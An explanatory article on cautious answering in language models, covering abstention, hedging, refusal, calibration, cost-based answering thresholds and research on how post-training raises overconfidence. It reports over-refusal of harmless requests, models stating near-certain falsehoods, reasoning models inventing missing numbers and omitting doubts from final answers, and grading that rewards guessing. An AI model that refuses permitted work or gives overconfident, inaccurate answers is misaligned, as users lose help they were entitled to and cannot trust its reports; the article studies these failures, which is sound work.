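# Cautious answering in aligned language models: abstention, risk-averse decoding and claims under weak evidence

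## What a cautious answer is and when it pays to give one

A language model answers cautiously when it admits ignorance, softens a claim, declines a request, or chooses the reading of a request that could do the least harm. Language models are programs that write text by predicting it piece by piece, and assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training. Developers want some caution because an assistant with none states falsehoods as fact, but too much caution makes it withhold correct answers or refuse ordinary questions.

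Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, in a small test reported in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude said it was an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong (there is a Production Guild of Great Britain). None of them showed caution by saying it didn't know or asking where the user had seen the abbreviation.

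An answer like that is the product of three stages, and caution can be added or lost at any of them. Developers first train a network on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one), which produces a base model. The base model's probabilities reflect what text tends to follow what, so it will complete "The capital of France is" correctly, but it will complete a sentence about a stranger's birthday just as fluently, with a date that is merely plausible.

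Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining and turns the base model into an assistant. It includes supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, preference optimization, which trains the model towards responses that people prefer or that a reward model scores highly as a proxy for their preferences, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers and users intend, takes place during post-training.

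The third stage is decoding, in which a rule turns the trained model's next-token probabilities into text. The simplest rule takes the most probable token at every step. Another draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. Neither rule accounts for the consequences of the text being wrong.

### Five behaviours that people call conservative

"Conservative" can describe at least five things a model might do, and a concrete case of each is helpful. Several cases come from the Model Spec, the public document in which OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave. The version of 27 October 2025 contains many example answers, both good and bad (OpenAI, 2025).

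Abstention is declining to answer because the answer is unknown or the evidence is insufficient. For example, OpenAI thinks an assistant asked for the MD5 hash of "gremlin" (a 32-character string that nobody can work out by intuition) should reply that it is not sure and point to a tool that computes hashes. A hedge keeps the answer but weakens the claim. In an example about large animals that died out in the last ice age, the approved answer gives "over 100 species", while the disapproved one gives 127.

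Refusal means declining a request because it seems harmful or forbidden. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, and OpenAI's example is an assistant that will not write an argument for limiting city buildings to three storeys. A model can also comply but choose a milder reading of the request. If a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader, the approved answer takes "good" to mean effective, sets the moral sense aside, and discusses industrialization.

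Risk aversion, in the strict sense, means preferring a more certain option to a gamble of equal or higher expected value, and has nothing to do with politeness or safety. For example, a risk-averse person might take a guaranteed $50 over a coin flip for $110 or nothing.

Abstaining and hedging are forms of caution about error, while refusing and choosing the milder reading are forms of caution about harm. A model can have either kind without the other, because the first responds to uncertainty about whether the answer is right and the second to uncertainty about what the user will do with it. For example, a model may refuse to describe a dangerous procedure that it could describe perfectly, but still print a hash when it has no way to determine the correct value.

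Abstentions and refusals are often worded alike. "I can't answer that" could be either, so a researcher who only counts such replies will mix them. In one of OpenAI's cases, a user shares a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI marks down both a flat "I can't answer that" and a guess that the pill looks like ibuprofen. The approved reply explains that the label is illegible and asks for the name of the drug. This reply is cautious about error in a setting where error could cause harm, and such settings are probably where abstention and refusal are most often confused.

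### Calibration is a different property from caution

A model's confidence is its estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. Researchers measure it from the probabilities the model assigns to its words or from a number the model gives when prompted. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

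Calibration doesn't determine how a model uses its confidence. Suppose a model faces 1,000 obscure questions, has 30% confidence in its best guess on each, and 300 of those guesses are right. The model is perfectly calibrated on these questions, but if it answers them all without a caveat, it states 700 falsehoods. Now suppose another model has 40% confidence in guesses that are right 90% of the time, and abstains whenever its confidence is below 50%. It answers none of the 1,000 questions and makes no errors, but it would have got 900 right. Abstaining on questions the model would have answered correctly is over-abstention, and here it is due entirely to poor calibration.

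For base models the two properties actually pull against each other, and Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Mix genuine text with an equal amount of random errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort the pile: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The share of errors in what the model generates then satisfies

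error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate in the sorting task) − |V|/|E| − δ.

For birthdays missing from the training data, no sorting method can do well, so the first term is large. The second is small because each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how much probability the model puts on the statements it favours and how often those statements occur in real text. Training on next-word prediction pushes δ towards zero. When δ is near zero, the model must produce errors, even if its training text contained none. In a simplified setting, the error rate is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the base model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

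A larger δ lowers this bound. A model that completes every prompt with "I don't know" makes no errors, but its output no longer resembles the text it learned from, so δ rises until the bound is zero or less. Kalai and colleagues conclude that aligned models should not hallucinate, meaning produce plausible falsehoods, and hence should be poorly calibrated. The calibration in their theorem concerns the model's distribution over whole texts, not the confidence it reports. A model that departs from that distribution by abstaining on every unknown birthday can still be right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence.

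Calibration in the everyday sense is often poor too. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tested six small and medium-sized open-weight models on eight datasets, and scored their reliability using token probabilities and agreement among repeated samples. Average confidence was between 74% and 97%, while the error rate ranged from 3% for extracting fields from text into a structured format to 80% for open factual questions. Overconfidence was worst where the models were most often wrong, which is where confidence estimates are most needed.

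### The answering rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. A model that is right with probability p can expect

p − (1 − p)L

from answering. It should answer when this exceeds 0, the value of abstaining. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, and so

p > t, where t = L/(1 + L).

The model should answer when its probability of being right, p, is above the threshold t, or equivalently when its odds of being right, p/(1 − p), are better than L to 1.

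Chow proposed the cost-based model in 1970 for classifiers that can reject an uncertain input instead of labelling it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2023) calls that work pioneering. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold for language models by maximising expected utility.

Take a model that is 60% likely to be right. With L = 1, answering is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 and the model should answer. With L = 3 it is worth 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 and the model should keep quiet. Its knowledge is the same in both cases. Here is what answering is worth at several penalties and probabilities:

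| Penalty L | Threshold t | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −1.8 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −6.0 | −3.0 | 0 |

The entries all follow from (1 + L)(p − t), a simpler form of the same expression. A decision on the wrong side of the threshold therefore loses little when p is close to t, and a lot when p is far below t and the penalty is high.

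The top row is plain accuracy scoring, which does not penalise wrong answers. The threshold is zero, so a guess with any chance of being right is better than abstaining, and a guess with no chance loses nothing. The best policy under this scoring is to give the most probable answer to every question, even when its probability is low. This confidence-maximising policy is the natural baseline for comparison with cautious ones, partly because most popular benchmarks score this way.

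Outside a test, errors do harm, but nobody states how much. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift, and that overstating the limit is worse than a small slip while helping a student revise. Some evaluations use a "net score" of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error, which fixes the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. Kalai and colleagues consider this better than a threshold of zero, but say it cannot suit every question. They propose open rubrics, which are test questions that state how errors and abstentions will be scored, so that the model doesn't have to guess L as well as the answer.

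They prefer to word such rubrics as a reward for abstaining: 1 for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the earlier scheme, with L = t/(1 − t). At least for someone who maximises expected score, 75% credit for abstaining is therefore equivalent to a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer.

The rule takes p as given, so a poorly calibrated model can apply it correctly and still lose points. Suppose a model has 80% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time, and the penalty is 3. Its confidence is above the threshold of 0.75, so it answers. At 80% accuracy it would gain an average of 0.2 points a question, but at its actual accuracy it loses 0.6. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) points out that, in pattern recognition generally, Chow's rule no longer gives the best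 trade-off between mistakes and rejections once the estimated probabilities contain errors. The paper instead uses a separate threshold for each class of data. Similarly, a language model might use one threshold for medical questions and another for arithmetic if its overconfidence differed between them.

Some users have a ceiling on errors in mind and no price per error. Two measures matter to them: coverage, the share of questions the model answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those it answers. Say the model would be wrong on a fraction μ of all questions and the user will accept a selective risk of at most α. In the ideal case every abstention removes a question the model would have got wrong. After abstaining on a fraction a, it still has μ − a wrong answers out of 1 − a, and keeping that ratio at or below α requires

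a ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

Kotte applies this to picking out names of people, places and organisations in news text. A model with 72 billion parameters had an error rate of 0.24, and to reach 0.10 it would have to abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs. A model with 3 billion parameters, which had an error rate of 0.42, would have to abstain on at least 35.6%. A model that cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones would have to abstain on far more inputs, possibly all of them.

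The same arithmetic applies to harm. Let q be the probability that a user means to misuse an answer, H the damage if so, and B the benefit to an honest user. Helping is worthwhile when (1 − q)B exceeds qH. But q is a belief about the person asking, so improving a model's estimate of p does not improve its estimate of q.

### Cost sensitivity is not yet risk aversion

A risk-neutral agent would abstain at p = 0.6 when L = 3, because answering has an expected value of −0.6 and abstaining has an expected value of 0. Responding to a penalty in this way is cost sensitivity. Risk aversion in the strict sense requires turning down a gamble whose expected value is at least as good as that of the safe option.

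With a 60% chance of being right (p = 0.6) and a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer (L = 1), answering is worth +0.2, so abstaining would count as cautious. An agent that counts every loss double values answering at 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.2 and abstains. A risk-neutral agent that believes the penalty is 2 arrives at the same value and also abstains, so an observer who sees only that choice cannot tell which agent made it. A risk-neutral agent with the right penalty may also abstain because it underestimates its own knowledge. If it puts its chance of being right at 45% instead of 60%, it values answering at −0.1.

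Observing many choices at different stated penalties narrows down why an agent abstains. An agent that doubles losses answers only when its confidence exceeds 2L/(1 + 2L), where L is the stated penalty. This threshold is 0.67 at L = 1 and 0.86 at L = 3, and at L = 0 the agent always guesses. A neutral agent that adds an unstated one-point penalty to every error, perhaps for embarrassment, also has a threshold of 0.67 at L = 1, but its threshold is 0.80 at L = 3, and at L = 0 it still abstains when its confidence is below one half. However, a neutral agent convinced that the true penalty is twice the stated one will match the loss-doubling agent at every value of L, so no number of such choices can distinguish them.

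Rewording the exam might help distinguish between these explanations. If an abstention earns 0.5 points, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0, nobody can lose points. An agent that counts losses double, measured from zero, should then go back to answering when it is 60% confident, but an agent that worries about damage outside the exam has no reason to change its behaviour. Simple lotteries with stated odds also help, because the agent's choices don't depend on its knowledge of the subject. Without controls of this kind, risk aversion is only one possible explanation for a model abstaining more than it should.

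### How OpenAI ranks right, hedged, absent and wrong answers

Developers do not publish a value of L for their assistants. The nearest thing is a ranking in OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025, which runs from best to worst as confident right answer, hedged right answer, no answer, hedged wrong answer and confident wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work or worked at OpenAI, cite a shorter form (right, then no answer, then wrong) and call it vague, with some justification.

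This vagueness matters because two developers could adopt the same ranking of outcomes and still build assistants that behave quite differently. Suppose the five outcomes are scored as follows: 1 for confident and right, 0.8 for hedged and right, 0 for silence, −0.5 for hedged and wrong, and −2 for confident and wrong. If the model has a probability p = 0.6 of being right, a plain answer has an expected score of −0.2 and a hedged one +0.28, so the model should hedge. More generally, it should stay silent when p is below about 38%, hedge up to about 88%, and answer plainly above that. If a hedged wrong answer instead scores −1.5, the ranking is unchanged, but the expected score of a hedged answer at p = 0.6 falls to −0.12, so the model should stay silent.

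OpenAI fills some of the gaps in the ranking with advice on when and how to hedge. An assistant should express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, change what the user does, and more explicitly when a mistake could cause financial loss or physical harm. In effect, L should rise with the stakes. By default, the assistant should use ordinary phrases such as "I think" rather than percentages. Hedging can also be a fault. It is a minor one to preface the correct, widely published hash of "hello" with "If I remember correctly", but a serious one to answer a question about a corporate takeover by calling it all speculation, because the user learns nothing.

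The worked examples also do not fit the ranking neatly. On a hard competition math problem, OpenAI gives the same grade, "minor issues", to an assistant that tries two approaches and reports failure and to one that gives a flawed solution but flags the doubtful step. Under the ranking, the first should get a higher grade. An assistant that immediately declines because the question is too hard fails outright, as does one that confidently gives a wrong solution. An abstention therefore counts as caution only after a real attempt.

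OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The current version dates from 29 October 2026, when OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of these, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, and the revision removed much of the detailed style guidance. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and judged them philosophically and practically similar. A reversal on uncertainty is therefore unlikely, but the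 five-step ranking is best cited as OpenAI's position in October 2025.

Every version of the Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but how they actually behave has to be tested. If a model makes fewer false statements after post-training, it may have learned more, become better calibrated, or begun to require more confidence before making a claim. If it declines more often, it may be declining questions it cannot answer or requests it has learned to treat as dangerous. Which of these behaviours does alignment training increase?

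## How post-training changes a model's confidence

Post-training usually leaves a model overconfident. It also teaches the model to decline some questions the base model would have answered. Both can happen to the same model, partly because researchers measure confidence in different ways, and a change in one measure may not appear in another.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe three ways to read a model's confidence. The first is token probabilities, which exist for every answer but are never shown to chatbot users. The second is stated confidence ("I'm 80% sure"), which users can see. It varies with the wording of the prompt, and it depends on both how well the model detects its own uncertainty and how well it puts that uncertainty into words. The third is behaviour, such as hedging or abstaining, which people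 react to most but which isn't expressed as a number. A model can be well calibrated on one of these and badly calibrated on another.

The usual score for calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. An ECE of 0.20 means that confidence differs from accuracy by 20 percentage points on average. A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't show which answers to trust. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and attaches 60% confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero. If an error loses 3 points, so that the threshold for answering is 0.75, this model abstains on every question.

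AUROC, a score that detects that failure, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect sorting. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model that inflates them all by the same amount keeps the same score. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), is affected by both kinds of failure. The answering rule needs confidence that is the right size and also separates right answers from wrong ones.

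### Pretraining gives calibration without abstention

Base models tend to have well-calibrated token probabilities, at least on multiple-choice questions. The best-known evidence is a pair of charts from OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to options A to D closely matched how often those options were right, but afterwards the match was much worse.

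A well-calibrated base model can still make things up, and Kalai's theorem ties its errors to the facts that appear only once in its training text. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated how much a sample has missed by counting the items that appear in it once. If many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others probably don't appear at all, and the model can only guess those. Country capitals appear often, and models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove a partial converse. In the theorem's simplified setting, some calibrated model has an error rate no higher than about the share of facts seen once, so the theorem's bound is close to exact.

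Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem, and the theorem already allows for such text. A person who writes that they don't know someone's birthday is reporting their own ignorance. A base model that imitates the sentence learns how often people admit ignorance, but little about what it doesn't know itself.

Models can still guess after post-training, which ought to teach them to abstain when they don't know the answer. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

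### Why right-or-wrong grading makes guessing dominant

Kalai and colleagues attribute much of models' guessing to tests that grade answers only as right or wrong. Under such grading, any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". They prove that such a guess always exists, because the list of possible answers is finite and one of them is right, so at least one answer must have some chance whatever the model's beliefs are.

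"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines how ten popular benchmarks grade "I don't know". Nine give it no credit. The tenth, WildBench, has language models grade responses to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a response that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 for a fair response that contains hallucinations.

Two OpenAI models show what this does to a ranking. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. By accuracy o4-mini is the better model. If each error costs a point, o4-mini scores about −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini about −5. (Even GPT-5-mini would have done better under that penalty by declining everything.)

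This argument about incentives explains why a developer who chooses between models by accuracy will tend to keep the one that guesses, but it doesn't measure how much of any model's overconfidence arose that way. GPT-5-mini is something of a counterexample, since OpenAI released it despite its lower accuracy.

### Preference training rewards sounding sure

Preference optimization can more directly reduce how much doubt a model expresses. The reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses, and if it gives lower scores to responses that express doubt, the language model will learn to stop expressing it.

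Two studies from 2024 found this bias in the reward models of the time. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave an open reward model questions about capital cities, each paired with only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that expressed certainty ("strengtheners") scored 0.82, and openings that expressed doubt ("weakeners") scored −1.86. Because the replies contained no answer, the differences can only come from the wording.

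The ranking is a little surprising, since plain statements beat emphatic ones by a wide margin. The human preference data behind the reward model have a similar pattern. Annotators did not favor emphatic language, and they mildly disliked expressions of doubt. Strengtheners appeared slightly more often in the responses they rejected (2.95%) than in those they chose (2.72%), and so did weakeners (5.02% against 4.47%). In direct comparisons, annotators chose weakened text 9% less often than plain text.

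A dislike of doubt can teach a model to leave out "I think". That alone will make it sound surer to its users, even if it never claims to be certain, because readers treat a plain statement as a confident one. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people only the opening of an AI's answer and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They chose to rely on it nearly 90% of the time when the opening was plain, about as often as when it expressed certainty. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

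In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested numbers instead of phrases by adding a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy of a response and a low score (0 to 3) to another. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when people had originally rejected the response. Language models trained with preference optimization also favored high scores. On a set of common-sense questions, their stated confidence clustered near the top of the scale, while the same models had used more of the scale before preference training.

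To test whether the two findings were causally linked, Leng and colleagues retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones, then trained language models against it. Those models were better calibrated than models trained on the same prompts with the original reward model. Compared with ordinary preference training, the change cut the expected calibration error of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by 6.4 points on grade-school math problems, and accuracy rose by 2.7 points. This is fairly good evidence that the reward model's bias causes some of the overconfidence in models' self-reports.

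### Near-certain errors multiply

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent comparison of token probabilities before and after post-training. Huang and colleagues asked five base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the post-trained version of each, the same 22,267 factual questions, many about obscure people and works. Each model gave its most probable answer. Huang and colleagues measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities and counted the wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95%.

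| Model | Near-certain errors, base → post-trained | Increase | Share of near-certain answers that are wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 14.1× | 3.9% → 24.8% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 35.4× | 2.6% → 25.6% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 15.7× | 2.6% → 10.7% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 10.0× | 3.2% → 10.5% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
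| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 19.8× | 3.7% → 23.5% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

The multiples overstate the change in reliability, because post-trained models give many more near-certain answers overall, both right and wrong. The fourth column, calculated from the published counts, accounts for this. If a model is calibrated, at most 5% of the answers it gives with at least 95% confidence should be wrong. All five base models meet this standard, but all five post-trained models have error rates two to five times the limit.

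Two annotators checked 500 of the near-certain errors by hand and confirmed 493 as falsehoods, so grading mistakes don't explain the result. The direction of the change is more trustworthy than its exact size, because an appendix gives different counts for the same models. For Qwen3-8B, the count rises tenfold in the appendix, from 92 to 924, but thirty-five-fold in the main comparison. The post-trained models are also more accurate than their base models in the appendix but less accurate in the main comparison. On the appendix's figures, the share of near-certain answers that are wrong rises from about 1% or less to between 6% and 15%, which is milder than the main result but still too high for a calibrated model.

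#### How much is due to the chat format

Post-trained models normally receive questions inside a chat template, a fixed layout that labels the user's text and the assistant's. This template, rather than the training itself, might make the models overconfident. To check, Huang and colleagues also gave three post-trained models the question without the template.

Removing the chat template reduced near-certain errors, but they stayed well above the base models' level. Mistral-7B made 63 as a base model, and after post-training it made 1,630 with the template and 864 without it. The corresponding counts were 92, 924 and 378 for Qwen3-8B, and 18, 637 and 108 for LLaMA-3-8B. Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the model's weights account for most of the overconfidence. Their counts don't really support "most", because removing the template eliminates about half of the increase in Mistral-7B,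 two thirds in Qwen3-8B and 85% in LLaMA-3-8B. The comparison is also imperfect, because the base models saw two worked examples before each question, while the printed prompt for the condition without the template has none. A safer reading is that post-training raises confidence even outside the chat format, and that the format adds a lot on these questions.

#### Which stage does it

Some developers publish the intermediate versions of their models, so researchers can test each training stage separately. Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe applied to LLaMA-3.1-8B, starts with supervised fine-tuning. It then uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and finally reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Huang and colleagues ran all the questions on the version from each stage.

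| Version | Questions answered with near-certainty | Near-certain errors | Share of near-certain answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.8% | 63 | 4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 14.4% | 258 | 8% |
| After DPO | 24.1% | 621 | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning | 28.5% | 852 | 13% |

Every stage of post-training makes overconfidence worse, so preference training can't be the only cause. Fine-tuning on example conversations already doubles the share of near-certain answers that are wrong, before training introduces any reward for sounding sure.

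In a second series, built on Mistral-7B, near-certain errors fell from 186 to 13 after fine-tuning, then rose to 655 after DPO. The initial drop seems to contradict the first series, but it comes from how confidence was measured. The fine-tuned model answered in full sentences, which contain many words, such as "the" and "official", that other words could easily replace. The lower probabilities of these words pull down the average even when the model is sure of the fact. With the cut-off at 80% instead of 95%, the fine-tuned model made slightly more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341). The same problem affects any comparison of token probabilities between a model that gives short answers and one that gives wordy ones.

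#### What happens inside the network

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, 32 in Mistral-7B. Huang and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. They tracked the margin, the gap between the scores of the top two tokens. The margin stayed near zero through the first 26 layers, then grew past 4 points within about three layers.

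Huang and colleagues looked only at answers that ended up near-certain. Among those, the base model's answers had the same late surge in confidence, and so did correct answers. The surge seems to be how these networks reach near-certainty, whether the answer is right or wrong. Post-training makes it happen more often on wrong answers, but the evidence doesn't show that post-training damages the last few layers.

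When Mistral-7B made a near-certain error, the right answer usually ranked well below its top choice. The median rank of the right answer's first token among the model's candidates was 42 for obscure subjects and 6 for better-known ones. The network still keeps some information about the error that its output probabilities don't reflect. Simple classifiers that read the middle layers of a Mistral-7B model after heavy DPO training separated right from wrong near-certain answers with an AUROC of about 0.78.

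#### Asking again doesn't help much

A common way to catch a made-up answer is to ask the same question several times and distrust the answer if it changes. Huang and colleagues tried this on errors that models had made with near certainty, drawing ten new answers for each at a temperature of 0.7 (a higher temperature flattens a model's probabilities and makes its text more varied). The errors persisted, with the model naming the same wrong person or thing again, in 68.4% of cases for the post-trained Mistral-7B and 72.3% for Qwen3-8B. The right answer appeared in at most about 7% of the new answers.

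Among near-certain answers, agreement between samples therefore barely predicts whether an answer is true. It detected errors with an AUROC of 0.535 in Mistral-7B and 0.516 in Qwen3-8B, barely better than chance. It may still help detect less confident errors. In an experiment on stated penalties, Kalai and colleagues reduced the error rates of four frontier models by checking two samples for consistency.

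Other fixes that don't change the model's weights did little better. Huang and colleagues tested five, and none removed more than 8.3% of the wrong answers given with near certainty while keeping at least 97% of right answers. One model lost about a third of its right answers when told to reply "I do not know" if unsure.

#### Putting a ceiling on preference training

Their own remedy changes the training. In DPO, each example has a preferred response and a rejected one. Let Δ be the amount by which training has widened the gap between their log-probabilities, compared with the starting model. The loss for the pair is

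−ln σ(βΔ),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1, and β sets the strength of the training. The slope of this loss is −βσ(−βΔ). It shrinks as Δ grows but never reaches zero, so there is always some pressure to widen the gap further. If the preferred response states a fact that the model has no knowledge of, the model can still lower its loss by becoming surer of it.

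The bounded version replaces βΔ with the smaller of βΔ and a ceiling M. Once βΔ reaches M, the slope is zero and the pair no longer affects training. M is at most 3.8 and is lower where the starting model was uncertain, so training can add less confidence there.

With one pass through the preference data, the bounded method produced 2.4% to 10.8% fewer near-certain errors than standard DPO. Huang and colleagues report a larger reduction, 35.3%, from a stress test in which they trained a post-trained Mistral-7B for many passes. The model made 1,615 near-certain errors before this training. After eight passes, it made 2,409 with standard DPO and 1,559 with the bounded method. The bounded method therefore prevented nearly all of the additional overconfidence but removed very little of what was already there. On Qwen3-8B, where standard DPO did not widen the margins much, the bounded method made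 no real difference.

### Replications on other models

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) also found that calibration worsened after post-training, using a different kind of question. The study tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the post-trained models without a chat template and 0.220 with one. Accuracy rose by nearly 5 points over the same steps.

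Here the template accounts for less than a fifth of the damage, far less than on the open-ended questions Huang and colleagues used. This may be because a multiple-choice answer is a single letter in either format, so the template can't change its length or style. ECE roughly doubled in the 70-billion-parameter Llama (0.057 to 0.109) but rose about sevenfold in the smallest Gemma (0.062 to 0.421).

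Stated confidence also became less well calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this was partly because models are more confident in answers that appear to be their own. They showed each post-trained model a question and an answer, placing the answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, depending on how they asked the model for its confidence. Presenting the model's answer as the user's suggestion therefore improves calibration without retraining.

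People outside the laboratories cannot easily tell whether the largest current models follow the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures.

### Unanswerable questions

The questions above all have answers, but many real questions have none, or none that the model could give without more information. For example, a user might ask how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets to test whether models notice when this happens. Some questions have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others are subjective, out of date or missing key details. For the math and science part, the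 researchers took standard exam problems and deleted everything before the final question.

A language model judged whether each response counted as an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Abstention is defined broadly and includes pointing out a false premise, answering with a clear caveat, and asking for missing information such as a dog's weight. The main score is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the tested model abstained.

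Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the Tülu 3 versions, and their results at first seem to contradict Huang's. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO raised recall on most types of question. On questions with missing context, however, recall dropped sharply during fine-tuning, perhaps because the training data contain few such examples. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers then lowered recall.

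The same fine-tuning and preference training made one model more likely to abstain on many unanswerable questions and more likely to be near-certain of false answers. These results are compatible because a question with a false premise or no known answer often looks different from an ordinary one, and a model can learn from examples to respond to that difference. But a question about an obscure novelist looks just like a question about a famous one, so to abstain, the model has to respond to a gap in its own knowledge, which is much harder to teach by example.

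Both groups found that reinforcement learning on checkable answers made matters worse, and training for step-by-step reasoning appears to do the same. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary chat models they came from. Abstention fell by 24% on average, and it fell even in math and science, where the reasoning models were generally more accurate. When a math problem was missing a number, they often invented one. Giving s1.1 a larger budget of reasoning tokens raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat or fell. The written reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer.

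Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training reward favours definite answers, which fits the argument about right-or-wrong grading. The evidence is limited, though, because both models date from early 2025 and OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when they varied its reasoning effort. They also found that a system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall in both reasoning and ordinary models, with little extra abstention on answerable questions. The models therefore seem to have some ability to spot flawed questions that they don't use by default.

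### Where post-training adds caution

The strongest evidence that chat training can teach abstention about a model's own knowledge comes from studying models' internal workings. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traced the circuits of a Claude model and found that declining was the default response to a question about a named person. A group of internal features pushed the model towards saying that it couldn't answer, unless other features that responded to familiar names switched that group off.

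Ferrando and colleagues also found, in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025), that Google's base Gemma model already had internal signals that separated familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They could make the chat version decline questions about famous people, or invent facts about unknown ones, by strengthening or weakening those signals. Apparently the signals come from pretraining, and chat training links them to declining to answer.

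A default like this fails when a model recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact. That would fit Huang's results, where near-certain errors were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month. A model has probably seen these names without learning much about them. The link is speculative, since nobody has traced the circuit in the models Huang and colleagues tested.

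GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of SimpleQA questions when the prompt didn't mention a penalty for errors. When the prompt said there was no penalty, it declined only 1.5%, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%. The earlier abstentions therefore reflected a policy about when to answer, and that policy reduced the number of questions the model got right.

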